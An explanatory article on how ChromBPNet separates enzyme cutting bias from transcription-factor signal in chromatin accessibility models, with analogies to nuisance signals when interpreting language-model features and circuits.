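# Separating enzyme bias from biology in chromatin models, and what the method offers for interpreting language models

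## What is being separated, and why does it matter for reading a model?

ChromBPNet is a neural network that predicts from a stretch of DNA sequence how open that stretch is to proteins in a particular kind of cell. Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *ChromBPNet* to find the short DNA patterns that control gene activity. Its training data come from enzymes that cut DNA, and those enzymes cut some sequences more readily than others, whatever the cell is doing. A network trained on the raw measurements therefore learns the enzyme's bias along with the biology. To separate the two, Pampari and colleagues used a small second network to account for the enzyme's effect and interpreted only the remainder.

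People who interpret language models face what looks like a similar problem. They want to know which concepts and procedures a model uses, but the internal signals they study also carry simpler information: which word is present, how common it is, where it appears, and how the text is laid out. Both cases involve a nuisance signal, a regularity that helps a model fit its data but is not what the investigator wants to learn about.

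### Open DNA and the enzymes that measure it

A liver cell and a white blood cell carry essentially the same DNA but use different genes. Much of the difference comes from transcription factors, proteins that bind to DNA and raise or lower the activity of genes. Each factor tends to bind a short recurring pattern, called its motif, of roughly 4 to 25 letters (A, C, G or T). Patterns this short occur throughout a genome of three billion letters. In any one cell type, factors occupy only a small fraction of the matching sites, so motif matches alone are a poor guide to where factors bind.

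Packaging accounts for part of the gap. DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, with 147 letters on each spool, and most proteins have trouble reaching the wound DNA. Chromatin is DNA together with its packaging, and chromatin accessibility is how open a given stretch of it is to proteins. Some factors, called pioneers, can bind closed chromatin and start to open it, while others need an existing opening. In both cases the bound DNA tends to be open, so a map of open chromatin is also a rough map of the DNA that regulates genes.

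Two laboratory assays produce such maps. DNase-seq uses DNase-I, an enzyme that cuts DNA. ATAC-seq uses Tn5, an enzyme that inserts short artificial sequences into DNA, breaking it. Both enzymes work mostly where the chromatin is open. The laboratory sequences the resulting fragments and aligns them to the genome, and the end of each sequenced fragment (a "read") marks one cut. An interval that collects many reads is open chromatin, as *Identification of transcription factor binding sites using ATAC-seq* explains. A stretch with a strong signal is called a peak, and a stretch with little or no signal is called a background region.

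The same data also contain finer information. In a window of 1,000 letters, the total number of reads is the count, which measures how open the window is overall. The profile is how those reads are distributed over the 1,000 positions. A protein sitting on open DNA shields the letters beneath it from the enzyme, so the profile can show a local dip in cuts, called a footprint, where the protein is bound. Vierstra, Lazar and colleagues (2020), in *Global reference mapping of human transcription factor footprints*, put the width of a footprint at about 7 to 35 letters. In principle, one experiment could locate bound factors of many kinds to within a few letters.

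Enzyme bias, the tendency to cut some DNA sequences more readily than others, can produce gaps that look like protein footprints. *ChromBPNet*, an undated set of slides by Shcherbina, Pampari and Kundaje, illustrates this with an imaginary enzyme that cuts only at the letter C. The example sequence has thirty letters and four Cs. Even if the whole stretch were open, cuts would appear at only four positions, and the ten letters between the second and third Cs would look like a footprint with no protein nearby. Real enzymes are less extreme, but DNase-I's preference for some short sequences over others still spans more than two orders of magnitude. *Reproducible inference of transcription factor footprints in ATAC-seq and DNase-seq datasets* (Karabacak Calviello, Hirsekorn and colleagues, 2019) showed that Tn5's preferences differ from those of DNase-I.

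### The footprints that naked DNA also had

The hundredfold figure comes from *Analysis of optimized DNase-seq reveals intrinsic bias in transcription factor footprint identification* (He, Meyer and colleagues, *Nature Methods*, 2014), which opened a dispute about how many footprints were real. Analysts usually look for footprints by lining up many copies of one motif and averaging the cuts around them. This is the wrong procedure if the enzyme has sequence preferences, because every copy has nearly the same letters and averaging does not remove the enzyme's preference for them.

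He and colleagues started with CTCF, a factor that binds DNA in many cell types. Its pattern of cuts in chromatin differed clearly from the pattern in naked DNA, from which all protein had been removed, so its footprint did reflect binding. For the androgen receptor, a factor that responds to hormones, they found nearly the same pattern at sites where an independent experiment had found the receptor bound, at open sites that had the motif but showed no sign of the receptor, and in naked DNA. Another group had also reported the pattern at bound sites, and it fitted what was known of how the protein touches DNA. The cuts around the motif of the tumour suppressor p53 also matched those in naked DNA. He and colleagues then tested 36 factors. For every one, the number of cuts within a 200-letter window predicted binding better than a footprint score did, except for CTCF at the lowest false positive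 rates. The more closely a factor's cut pattern resembled the enzyme's bias, the less well its footprint predicted binding.

Enzyme bias cast doubt on some published discoveries. In 2012, Neph and colleagues used DNase-seq footprints to propose 289 new motifs, and took the close match between human and mouse footprints as a sign that evolution had conserved them. But as He and colleagues pointed out, the same enzyme had cut both genomes, which could also explain the match. All 15 of the new motifs for which they reported correlations had cut patterns close to what enzyme bias alone would produce. They concluded that these footprints were not evidence for new motifs, but did not rule out that new motifs exist.

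*DNase footprint signatures are dictated by factor dynamics and DNA sequence* (Sung, Guertin and colleagues, *Molecular Cell*, 2014) reached a similar conclusion the same year. Factors that stay on DNA only briefly left no footprint, and the fine pattern of cuts inside a footprint came from the DNA sequence rather than from the protein. Footprints can still reflect protein binding. When He and colleagues adjusted for the bias, most of the androgen receptor's signal disappeared, but for two other factors, JUN and ZBTB33, the adjustment uncovered a dip that the bias had obscured. Later maps seem to contain both protein footprints and enzyme bias. *Intrinsic bias estimation for improved analysis of bulk and single-cell chromatin accessibility* examined 4.5 million consensus footprints and found the expected valley in the average cut pattern, with two spikes inside it that lined up with DNase-I's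 estimated bias.

### A network that passed its tests

One can also train a network to predict the data from sequence and then examine what it learned. Unlike averaging over known motifs, this doesn't require anyone to specify the motifs beforehand. Pampari and colleagues began with a version that did not correct for the enzyme. They enlarged BPNet, an existing network for predicting where single factors bind, from 64 to 512 pattern detectors per layer. The network received 2,114 letters of DNA and predicted the count and the profile for the central 1,000. They trained one copy on ATAC-seq data and another on DNase-seq data, both from K562, a widely used human leukaemia cell line.

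The networks were accurate enough for someone who wanted only predictions. On chromosomes left out of training, predicted and measured counts in peaks had a correlation of 0.70 for ATAC-seq and 0.71 for DNase-seq. Predicted profiles matched measured ones nearly as well as two halves of the same experiment matched each other, which is about as well as any model could do with noisy data. The networks also separated peaks from background regions across whole chromosomes, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

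### How to ask a network which letters mattered

To find out what the networks relied on, Pampari and colleagues computed contribution scores. A contribution score measures how much one input, here a single DNA letter, moved the model's output relative to a reference input. Estimating this by changing one letter at a time and comparing predictions is slow, because each change requires another run of the network, and it can mislead.

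*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives a small example. Suppose an output grows with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, and both inputs are 1. Setting either input to 0 changes nothing, because the other is enough. The gradient (the effect of a tiny change) is also zero. By these tests neither input matters, although together they account for the entire output. A stretch of DNA with two copies of a motif could behave the same way when one copy would be enough.

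Their method, DeepLIFT, compares the actual input with a reference and divides up the whole difference in output. If $x$ is the input, $x_0$ the reference and $f$ the network's output, the contribution scores $C_i$ must satisfy

$$\sum_i C_i = f(x) - f(x_0).$$

In the example, with a reference of two zeros, the output goes from 0 to 1 and each input receives half the credit. To assign credit in a deep network, DeepLIFT divides the change in each unit's output by the change in its input, both measured from the reference. It then multiplies these ratios backwards through the layers, much as the chain rule multiplies derivatives, so a single backward pass scores every letter. The scores approximate Shapley values, a game-theory measure that gives each input its average effect over all the orders in which the inputs could be switched from reference to actual. DeepSHAP, a closely related method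 that Pampari and colleagues also name, is explicitly based on this connection and averages over several references.

The scores depend on the reference that the sequence is compared with. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing it by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For ChromBPNet, the reference was 20 shuffled copies of the same sequence, each of which kept the frequencies of neighbouring letter pairs. A high score therefore means that the particular arrangement of letters mattered. The count is a single output, so each letter gets one score for it. The profile has 1,000 outputs, so each letter gets a score for every position, and the method averages these, giving more weight to positions where the network predicts more cuts.

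Scores for a single stretch of DNA are hard to generalise from. *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)* (Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues, 2018) describes a procedure that turns scores from thousands of sequences into a short list of motifs. It slides a small window along each sequence, adds up the scores inside, and keeps windows whose totals stand out from a null distribution, for instance one computed on shuffled DNA. After trimming overlaps, it treats each remaining window as a "seqlet". It then compares the seqlets, first quickly by their short letter patterns, then more slowly by comparing each seqlet's scores with those of its 500 nearest neighbours. Finally, it clusters the seqlets and merges each cluster into one motif.

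Earlier work mostly examined the network's pattern detectors one by one. According to the technical note, a deep network spreads a single pattern over many detectors, so any one of them may show only a partial or redundant version. Contribution scores at the input combine the effects of all the detectors, and clustering these scores recovers the whole pattern.

### What the explanations showed

These tools found quite different motifs in the count and profile explanations of the K562 network trained on ATAC-seq. In the count explanations, TF-MoDISco recovered motifs for GATA-TAL, CTCF, SP1, NFYB and other factors known to drive accessibility in these cells. The profile explanations came from the same network and the same 30,000 peaks, but several of their motifs matched no known factor, and those that did match were rarer and distorted. Pampari and colleagues found that the top-ranking unexplained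 motifs strongly resembled the sequence preference of Tn5.

Enzyme bias affected the DNase-seq network less. Its count and profile explanations resembled each other, and only one motif, found in the profile explanations, matched DNase-I's preference. But Pampari and colleagues also report that DNase-I motifs "moderately dominate" the profile scores when one counts individual occurrences. In both assays, the enzyme seemed to influence where the cuts fell within a peak but not how many there were.

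The accuracy figures could not have revealed this, because the held-out chromosomes came from the same experiment as the training data, and Tn5 had cut them with the same preferences. Learning those preferences therefore improved a network's predictions of the held-out profiles. This wasn't really a mistake by the network, since the training objective rewarded a good fit to the observed cuts, and enzyme bias helps produce those cuts. It becomes a problem only when someone reads the profile explanation as showing which proteins bind where.

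Exposing the problem required interpreting the model, but Pampari and colleagues also had other evidence to draw on. They could compare each motif with databases of known factors and with experiments on where those factors bind, and they already knew Tn5's sequence preference. They could also check against the same network's count explanations, which were nearly free of the bias. Without this evidence, an unfamiliar motif with high scores could easily have been mistaken for a discovery, much as the 2012 motifs were.

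### Tokens, features and circuits

A language model processes text as tokens, which are chunks drawn from a fixed vocabulary, often words or pieces of words. Its basic task is to predict the next token. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list through a series of layers, which also bring in information from earlier tokens. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. Researchers examine them to find out what the model has computed about a text by a given layer.

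Single units in these networks are about as hard to interpret as single pattern detectors in a DNA network, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction in the activations, that is, a particular weighted combination of many units, which is taken to stand for one property of the text. A popular tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rebuild the activations from a few active features drawn from a large dictionary. In its basic form it turns an activation vector $x$ into a list of feature strengths $z$, computes a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ from them, and minimises

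$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second pushes most of the strengths to zero, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight. Someone then names each feature, usually after reading the passages in which it is most active or having another language model read them.

A circuit is a set of connected model components that together produce a behaviour. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and then reaches "Mrs" again. Many language models predict "Dalloway" with the help of two kinds of component. One kind records at each token which token came just before it. The other uses that record to find the earlier "Mrs" and copy what followed. Researchers typically test for such a circuit by disabling or swapping components and checking whether the prediction changes as expected.

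An SAE is trained to reconstruct whatever is in the activations, just as the DNA network was trained to predict whatever was in the profile. If some uninteresting regularity makes up a large part of the activations, the SAE can reduce its reconstruction error by using features to represent it. There is also no database of known concepts, comparable to the databases of known motifs, for checking a feature that someone has named from its top passages.

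Four regularities could play the role that Tn5 plays in ATAC-seq, but each can also be what a researcher wants to study.

Token identity is the most obvious example. A feature named "legal proceedings" might actually respond to the token "court" wherever it occurs, including in "tennis court".

Frequency is how often a token occurs in the training text. Specialist writing contains many rare tokens, so a feature that seems to detect medical expertise could instead be tracking rarity. If so, it would respond just as strongly to obscure place names.

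Position is where a token appears in the input. Because letters and emails open with greetings, a feature that seems to respond to greetings might actually be active on the first few tokens of any text.

Formatting includes line breaks, bullet points, headings and code indentation. A model often writes careful step-by-step answers as numbered lists, so a feature that seems to detect careful reasoning may respond just as strongly to a numbered shopping list.

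## How does ChromBPNet split enzyme bias from biology?

The uncorrected network predicted every cut with one set of weights, so the same filters captured both Tn5's preferences and transcription factor motifs. ChromBPNet uses two networks instead. A small bias model first learns Tn5's own cutting preferences. Pampari and colleagues then freeze its weights and train a larger residual model alongside it. The two models predict the data together, but researchers look for motifs only in the residual model.

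### An example with four positions

Suppose a protein sits on the second position of a four-position stretch of open DNA. An unbiased enzyme's cuts would fall in the proportions (0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3), with a dip at the protein. The real enzyme cuts more readily at the first two positions because of the letters around them, so if the stretch were evenly open, its cuts would fall in the proportions (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1).

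A cut needs both an open position and a sequence the enzyme can cut, so we multiply the two sets of numbers to get (0.12, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03). These sum to 0.22, and dividing each by 0.22 gives proportions of about (0.545, 0.182, 0.136, 0.136). Out of 220 cuts, we would expect 120, 40, 30 and 30 at the four positions. The second position looks more open than the third and fourth, even though it is protected by a protein and they are not. Dividing the observed proportions by the enzyme's preference and rescaling the results to sum to 1 recovers (0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3).

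The correction depends on how accurately the bias model estimates the enzyme's preference. If the model had learned a weaker preference, such as (0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15), the same division would give (0.400, 0.133, 0.233, 0.233). The dip at the second position reappears, but the first position still looks much more open than the third and fourth because some enzyme bias remains.

ChromBPNet leaves the measured cuts unchanged and does the multiplication inside the model. Doing the division on the measured cuts before training can produce values that no experiment could, because real profiles are sparse. When Pampari and colleagues used TOBIAS, an existing footprinting tool, its corrected profiles contained negative values. Their training loss cannot handle these, so they had to transform the profiles first.

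### Lining up the reads

Before training, analysts must assign each cut to a position. Tn5 works as a pair of joined molecules and inserts two adapters nine letters apart, one for each DNA strand. Each insertion therefore produces read starts in two places, and analysts shift both towards the midpoint. They usually shift reads on the + strand four letters forward and reads on the − strand five letters back. If the nine letters are numbered 1 to 9, the + strand read start moves from 1 to the midpoint at 5, but the − strand read start moves from 9 to 4.

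Pampari and colleagues found this one-letter mismatch in real data. For each strand, they tabulated the 24 letters around the shifted read starts. Both tables resembled Tn5's known motif, but they were offset by one letter. When they merged the strands, the average no longer looked like the motif, and a simple network trained on the merged data learned the distorted version. A bias model trained this way would attribute the wrong preferences to the enzyme. Shifting + strand reads by +4 and − strand reads by −4 aligns the strands, as some earlier groups had also reported. DNase-seq analysts usually apply no shift, but those strands were also misaligned, and shifting the − strand reads by +1 fixed it.

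### A small network and a large one

Like the uncorrected network, both networks take 2,114 letters of DNA, coded as four numbers per letter, and predict a count and a profile for the central 1,000 letters. They differ mainly in size and in how much surrounding DNA can affect the prediction at each position.

| | Bias model | Residual model |
|---|---|---|
| Filters per layer | 128 | 512 |
| Dilated layers | 4 | 8 |
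| Receptive field | 81 letters | 1,041 letters |
| Weights (approximate) | 0.2 million | 6.4 million |
| Training data | low-signal background regions | peaks, with some background regions |
| During joint training | frozen | trainable |

The receptive field is the stretch of DNA that can influence the network's internal signal at one position. The first layer of each network slides filters 21 letters wide along the sequence. Each dilated layer then combines the signal at the current position with the signals at two others, one on each side at equal distance. That distance is 2 letters in the first dilated layer and doubles with each layer after it. Four dilated layers give a receptive field of $21 + 2(2+4+8+16) = 81$ letters, and eight give $21 + 2(2+4+\dots+256) = 1{,}041$.

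A final filter, 75 letters wide, turns these signals into the profile and adds another 74 letters of reach. Each output position of the residual model then draws on 1,115 letters, so 1,000 neighbouring outputs need an input of 2,114 letters. A separate output predicts the count by averaging the internal signals over the window and converting the average into one number.

The bias model can be small because the enzyme's preference depends mainly on the letters close to the cut. Regulation of accessibility involves larger arrangements, such as several motifs at particular distances from one another, which a network that combines only 81 letters at a time is unlikely to learn. The bias model still has to be a network because a single table of letter preferences at each position, which many earlier models used, would average together different versions of the enzyme's motif. Pampari and colleagues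 found several subtly different versions when they interpreted their DNase-I bias models.

The bias model could learn biology despite its small size, because a single transcription factor motif is at most about 25 letters long and fits easily into the model's 81-letter window. If the bias model trained on DNA where factors bind, it could learn their motifs as well, and the residual model would then gain little from learning them. The choice of training data has to prevent this.

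### Training the bias model first

Pampari and colleagues train the bias model on regions where they expect little besides the enzyme's preference to shape the profile. They divide the genome into 2,114-letter windows that start every 1,000 letters, and discard any that overlap a peak or a region on a standard blacklist. They then pick twice as many of the remaining windows as there are peaks. They match these windows to the peaks in their share of Gs and Cs, so the bias model trains on DNA with roughly the same composition as the peaks it will later be applied to.

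Some of these windows may be weakly open and have transcription factors bound to them. Pampari and colleagues therefore keep only windows with very few reads. The cutoff is the first percentile of read counts in peaks, multiplied by a fraction below 1. They lower this fraction if the trained bias model contains transcription factor motifs.

It is easy to train the bias model incorrectly. Schreiber's *bpnet lite*, a separate implementation of ChromBPNet, once trained it on peaks by default, which version 0.8.0 corrected. The documentation for Stanford's *ChromBPNet-lite*, a pared-down version later merged back into the main package, recommends that most users download a pretrained bias model and warns against training a new one "without supervision."

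ChromBPNet fixes the bias model's weights after training it. If those weights could still change, the data would not determine how to divide the signal between the two networks. In the four-position example, a flat bias model and a residual model of (0.545, 0.182, 0.136, 0.136) would fit the cuts as well as the correct pair. So would infinitely many other pairs, because multiplying one network's value at a position and dividing the other's by the same amount leaves their product unchanged. With the bias model fixed at (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), only one residual profile fits.

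### Multiplying profiles and adding counts

For the profile, ChromBPNet multiplies the two networks' probabilities at each position $i$, as in the example:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{p_i^{\text{res}}\, p_i^{\text{bias}}}{\sum_j p_j^{\text{res}}\, p_j^{\text{bias}}}.$$

The preprint prints only the numerator. The division is necessary because the products don't add up to 1 (they added up to 0.22 above), and the released implementations carry it out in a slightly different way. Before a network outputs probabilities, it computes an unrestricted number for each position, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If the residual model's logits are $a_i$ and the bias model's are $b_i$, adding them before the softmax gives

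$$\frac{e^{a_i+b_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j+b_j}} = \frac{e^{a_i}e^{b_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}e^{b_j}},$$

which is the same renormalised product. Researchers in language processing have used this rule to train a model alongside a frozen biased one, under the name "product of experts".

The counts add instead:

$$\hat n = n^{\text{res}} + \gamma\, n^{\text{bias}}.$$

If the scaled bias model predicts 50 reads in a window and the residual model 450, the combined prediction is 500. The networks output logarithms of counts, so the software exponentiates both outputs, adds the results, and takes the logarithm of the sum. Both terms are positive, so the residual model can only add to the bias model's predicted count.

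The factor $\gamma$ rescales the bias model's predicted counts before joint training begins. This is needed because the bias model was trained on windows with very few reads and may also come from another experiment. In one test, Pampari and colleagues reused a single bias model from liver cancer cells for datasets of between 5 million and 250 million reads, where a count suited to one dataset would be far off for another. The profile needs no such factor because it consists of proportions, which don't depend on the number of reads.

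The preprint's formula for $\gamma$ appears to have its sign reversed. In print it is

$$\gamma = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum \big[\log(n^{\text{bias}}+1) - \log(n^{\text{obs}}+1)\big]\right),$$

where $n^{\text{obs}}$ is the observed count and the sum runs over the $N$ windows used for training and validation. Suppose the bias model predicts about 100 reads per window and the sample has about 400. The factor ought to be 4, but the printed formula gives about one quarter and would lower the bias model's prediction to 25. In a sample with only 25 reads per window, the formula would instead raise the prediction to about 400, and the residual model couldn't subtract the excess.

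The documentation of the released software supports the opposite sign. Stanford describes the training program as adjusting the bias model's counts to "roughly match the sequencing depth of the input sample", and only the reversed difference does that:

$$\gamma = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum \big[\log(n^{\text{obs}}+1) - \log(n^{\text{bias}}+1)\big]\right).$$

Least squares would give the same result, because the constant that minimizes squared error when added to the predicted log counts is the average of the observed minus predicted values. The printed version is most likely a typographical error.

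### What the residual model has left to learn

Joint training uses ten peaks for every background window. To vary the examples, the program shifts each peak at random by up to 500 letters, but it doesn't shift the background windows. Training stops after five passes in a row without improvement on a separate validation set, and the program then restores the best weights. Pampari and colleagues repeat the procedure five times with different chromosomes held out.

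For a window with $k_i$ observed cuts at position $i$ and $n$ cuts in total, the loss is

$$-\log\!\left(\frac{n!}{k_1!\cdots k_L!}\,\hat p_1^{\,k_1}\cdots \hat p_L^{\,k_L}\right) + \lambda\,\big(\log(1+n)-\log(1+\hat n)\big)^2,$$

with $L = 1{,}000$. The first term is the multinomial likelihood, with a minus sign and in logarithms. It measures how improbable the observed arrangement of cuts would be if each one fell independently according to the predicted profile. The second is the squared error in the count, measured in logarithms so that a prediction of half the true number costs about the same in a busy window as in a quiet one.

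Both terms compare the combined prediction with the raw data, so nobody ever has to supply a "corrected" profile as a target. The bias model still changes what the residual model learns. The factorials in the first term don't depend on the prediction. Differentiating the rest with respect to the residual model's logit gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial a_i} = n\,\hat p_i - k_i,$$

the predicted number of cuts at a position minus the observed number.

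If the residual model starts out flat in the 220-cut example, the combined prediction reflects only the enzyme's preference, which gives 88, 88, 22 and 22 cuts. The observed counts are 120, 40, 30 and 30, so the predicted counts minus the observed counts are −32, +48, −8 and −8. Training raises the residual model's logits at the first, third and fourth positions and lowers the one at the second, where the protein is. The differences vanish when the residual profile reaches (0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3). Without the protein, the observed counts would have matched the initial prediction, and the residual model would have had nothing to learn from them.

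A real residual model uses the same filters everywhere, so it can't set its logits freely in each window. It learns the sequence patterns that reduce these differences across many thousands of windows. Cakmakci and Li (2026) write in *DNA-aware evaluation and debiasing of sequence-to-function models* that the staged setup "shields" the larger network from learning features for what the bias model already captures. This protection depends on the bias model's accuracy. If the bias model underestimates the enzyme's preference, as in the weaker version above, training encourages the residual model to learn the rest of the enzyme bias, because doing so reduces the remaining differences.

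The weight $\lambda$ keeps one part of the loss from dominating the other. Cakmakci and Li point out that the multinomial term amounts to an ordinary cross-entropy multiplied by the number of reads, so windows with more reads have more influence on the loss. The squared error doesn't grow this way, so Pampari and colleagues set $\lambda$ to one tenth of the median count per window, which scales the count error with sequencing depth.

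For a rough sense of the balance, take a dataset with a median of 500 reads, so that $\lambda$ is 50. In a window with 500 reads, predicting only 250 adds about 24 to the loss. Spreading 500 cuts over the four positions by enzyme preference alone, and so missing the protein, adds about 55. The rule does not fix the balance in advance, since it also depends on how large the two errors turn out to be. BPReveal's *Adaptive Counts Loss*, the documentation of a feature in another software package for models of this type, gives the share of the loss that comes from counts as

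$$f = \frac{\lambda c}{\lambda c + p},$$

where $c$ is the count error and $p$ the profile error before weighting. To get a share of, say, 10 percent, one would have to know both errors beforehand.

The bias model uses the same kind of loss, but its training windows contain far fewer reads. The settings of one bias-model run at Stanford list a count weight of 2.7. If the same rule produced that weight, the median window had 27 reads spread over 1,000 positions. That is too few to show the enzyme's preference in any single window, so the bias model has to learn it from patterns that recur across many windows.

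### Taking the bias model away

After training, the software saves the rescaled bias model, the combined model and the residual model as separate files. The combined model predicts what the experiment would measure, enzyme bias included, so it is the one to compare with real data. The residual model predicts where cuts would fall if the enzyme had no preferences. ENCODE, a public project that catalogues the working parts of the genome, offers all three in its collection of ChromBPNet models and labels the residual model "Use for all biological discovery".

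Pampari and colleagues compute contribution scores as before, but on the residual model alone. For the profile, the two networks' logits add, and DeepLIFT passes credit through an addition unchanged. A letter's score for one of the combined model's logits is therefore the sum of its scores in the residual and bias models, and detaching the bias model removes exactly the bias model's score.

It also changes the weights in the profile score, which are larger at positions with more predicted cuts. The combined model therefore gives extra weight to positions that the enzyme favours, while the residual model's weights come from the corrected profile.

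The count scores don't separate as cleanly. ChromBPNet combines the two networks' count outputs using exponentials and a logarithm, so the credit a DNA letter receives through one network depends on how many reads the other predicts. Scoring the residual model's own count output avoids the problem.

The shuffled reference sequences remove a different nuisance, the effect of how often each dinucleotide, or pair of neighbouring letters, occurs. Shuffling preserves the real sequence's dinucleotide counts but can break up any longer pattern. For instance, ACGATGA can become ATGACGA, and both contain AC, CG, AT and TG once and GA twice.

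The residual model might predict more reads for any sequence rich in G and C, wherever those letters are. The shuffled copies have exactly as many Gs and Cs, so this effect raises their predictions equally and cancels in the difference. The same holds for any effect that depends only on how often each pair of adjacent letters occurs in the window. With an all-zero reference, which represents no DNA, these effects would remain in the difference, and DeepLIFT would have to include them in the letters' contribution scores.

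Shuffling removes only some effects of composition. It mixes letters across the whole 2,114-letter window, which scatters a short stretch of Gs and Cs in an otherwise AT-rich sequence. If the model responds to such stretches, they will still receive scores. The shuffled reference also can't replace the bias model. Tn5's preference extends over many more than two letters, so shuffling breaks up its preferred pattern just as it breaks up a transcription factor's motif. Both therefore still receive scores, which is why Tn5's motif ranked so high in the uncorrected network's profile scores even though those scores also used shuffled references.

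## What shows that the split worked?

The residual model may still have learned any enzyme preferences that the bias model missed. To check, Pampari and colleagues looked for known enzyme motifs in the residual model and compared it with outside evidence, such as which proteins a cell makes and where a different enzyme cuts.

### Why accuracy could not settle it

In K562, the combined model predicted the data about as well as the uncorrected network. Both fit the same raw cuts and can represent the enzyme's preferences. They differ only in which weights encode those preferences, and this has little effect on the predictions.

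Much of a network's profile accuracy comes from the enzyme anyway. To compare two profiles $p$ and $q$, Pampari and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles that never overlap. If $m$ is the average of the two, the distance is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}}.$$

The ChromBPNet software writes a report on each model it trains. One *Bias factorized ChromBPNet training and quality check report*, for an ATAC-seq model, gives the median distance from the measured profiles in peaks as 0.343 for the combined model and 0.394 for the bias model alone. On a rescaled version of this measure, where a flat profile scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1, the combined model scored 0.448 and the bias model 0.367. The small model of the enzyme's bias therefore reached about four fifths of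 the combined model's profile score. It did not predict counts well, with a correlation of −0.27 compared with 0.70 for the combined model.

Benchmarks of network design have the same limitation. *Early feature extraction drives model performance in high-resolution chromatin accessibility prediction* (Grover, Muser and colleagues, 2026) compares four families of networks on ATAC-seq data from four cell lines and four tumour samples. In these tests, the first few layers mattered more than the rest of the design. But the accuracy scores compare predictions with the measured signal, so a network could rank higher by fitting Tn5's bias more closely.

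The residual model should do worse on such a measure, because its predictions should leave out the enzyme bias that the measured data contain. Cakmakci and Li found that its profiles were further from the measured ones than those of any other ATAC-seq model they tested. A residual model that had lost some biology along with the bias would also fit worse, so the poor fit doesn't show whether the correction was right.

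### The enzyme's motifs disappear

Pampari and colleagues ran TF-MoDISco on 30,000 randomly chosen peaks from GM12878, a line of human white blood cells. Before correction, Tn5 motifs dominated the profile explanations. After correction, no Tn5 motifs were left, and the remaining motifs belonged to transcription factors known to be important in these cells. The remaining motifs also agreed with those from the count explanations, which the enzyme had barely affected. Correction also removed DNase-I motifs from the DNase-seq models.

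At one site on chromosome 20, the measured profile showed no clear footprint around a CTCF motif, but the corrected prediction showed one with an edge on each side of the motif. The contribution scores no longer highlighted the scattered letters that Tn5 prefers, and two weak motifs for the factor ZBTB7A became visible. Both had negative scores, meaning they lowered the prediction.

The quality report for one model gives a fuller list of 32 patterns, led by CTCF with 5,727 seqlets, SP1 with 4,601 and a GATA motif with 3,736. The software compares each pattern with a database that includes known transcription factor and enzyme motifs, and no pattern had an enzyme motif among its three closest matches. However, only 12 of the 32 patterns, accounting for about three quarters of the seqlets, matched a known factor at the strict threshold that the report recommends for most patterns. The other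 20 may be variants of known motifs or motifs of unfamiliar factors, but the database comparison can't rule out that some reflect an uncatalogued enzyme preference.

Motif discovery could also miss weak bias, because TF-MoDISco ignores windows with low scores. If the residual model still responded slightly to Tn5's preferred sequences across the genome, those responses might never form a motif.

### Inserting a motif into random DNA

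Marginal footprinting measures the model's response to a motif directly. In real DNA, a motif often has other motifs nearby, which makes it hard to isolate its effect. Pampari and colleagues instead insert it into the middle of many synthetic background sequences, whose share of Gs and Cs matches that of the peaks. They run the model on each sequence and on its reverse complement (the same DNA read from the other strand), flip the second prediction so that the positions line up, and average everything. With $B$ background sequences, the marginal footprint at position $i$ is

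$$F_i=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{y_i(s_b)+y_{L+1-i}(\bar s_b)}{2},$$

where $s_b$ is a background sequence containing the motif, $\bar s_b$ is its reverse complement, $L$ is 1,000, and $y_i$ is the predicted number of cuts at position $i$. The surrounding letters differ from one sequence to the next, so their effects tend to average out, while the motif's effect stays.

They first inserted the short sequence that best matched each enzyme motif. The bias models responded to every motif, and orders of magnitude more strongly to those for Tn5 than to those for DNase-I. The corrected models barely responded to either. To pass the released software's check, a corrected model's profile for each Tn5 motif should peak below 0.003. In the quality report, the peak averaged 0.001 over five motifs. If these values are probabilities that add up to 1 over 1,000 positions, a flat profile would also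 give 0.001.

Passing this test is good evidence that the residual model doesn't respond to the inserted motifs. But those motifs came from interpreting bias models. If the bias models had missed one of Tn5's preferences, the test would not have included it, and the residual model could have learned it and still passed.

A model that predicted a flat profile for every sequence would also pass this test, so Pampari and colleagues also inserted transcription factor motifs. The uncorrected footprints had a jagged pattern that closely matched the bias model's response to the same sequences. The corrected footprints were smoother, and their depth varied by factor. They were deep for CTCF and NRF1, moderate for SP1 and ELK, and shallow for NFYB.

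The residual model also kept some information about how motifs work together. In IMR90, a lung cell line, the factors FOS and TEAD have a joint motif. Inserting the two motifs with a 6-letter gap produced a stronger footprint than the sum of their separate footprints, and changing the gap removed the extra effect. A network trained on measurements of FOS binding, which involve neither Tn5 nor DNase-I, required the same gap.

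### A footprint without a protein

GM12878 cells don't make GATA factors, so nothing in them should leave a footprint at the GATA1 motif. Pampari and colleagues used these cells as a negative control. The uncorrected model predicted a GATA1 footprint identical to the one the bias model predicted, and the footprint disappeared after correction.

This is stronger evidence than the disappearance of Tn5 motifs, because the expected answer comes from gene expression and doesn't depend on a list of enzyme preferences. Without the correction, someone who read the footprint as a sign of binding would have concluded that a protein was active in cells that don't contain it. A similar control for a language model would require a feature or computation that researchers know to be absent.

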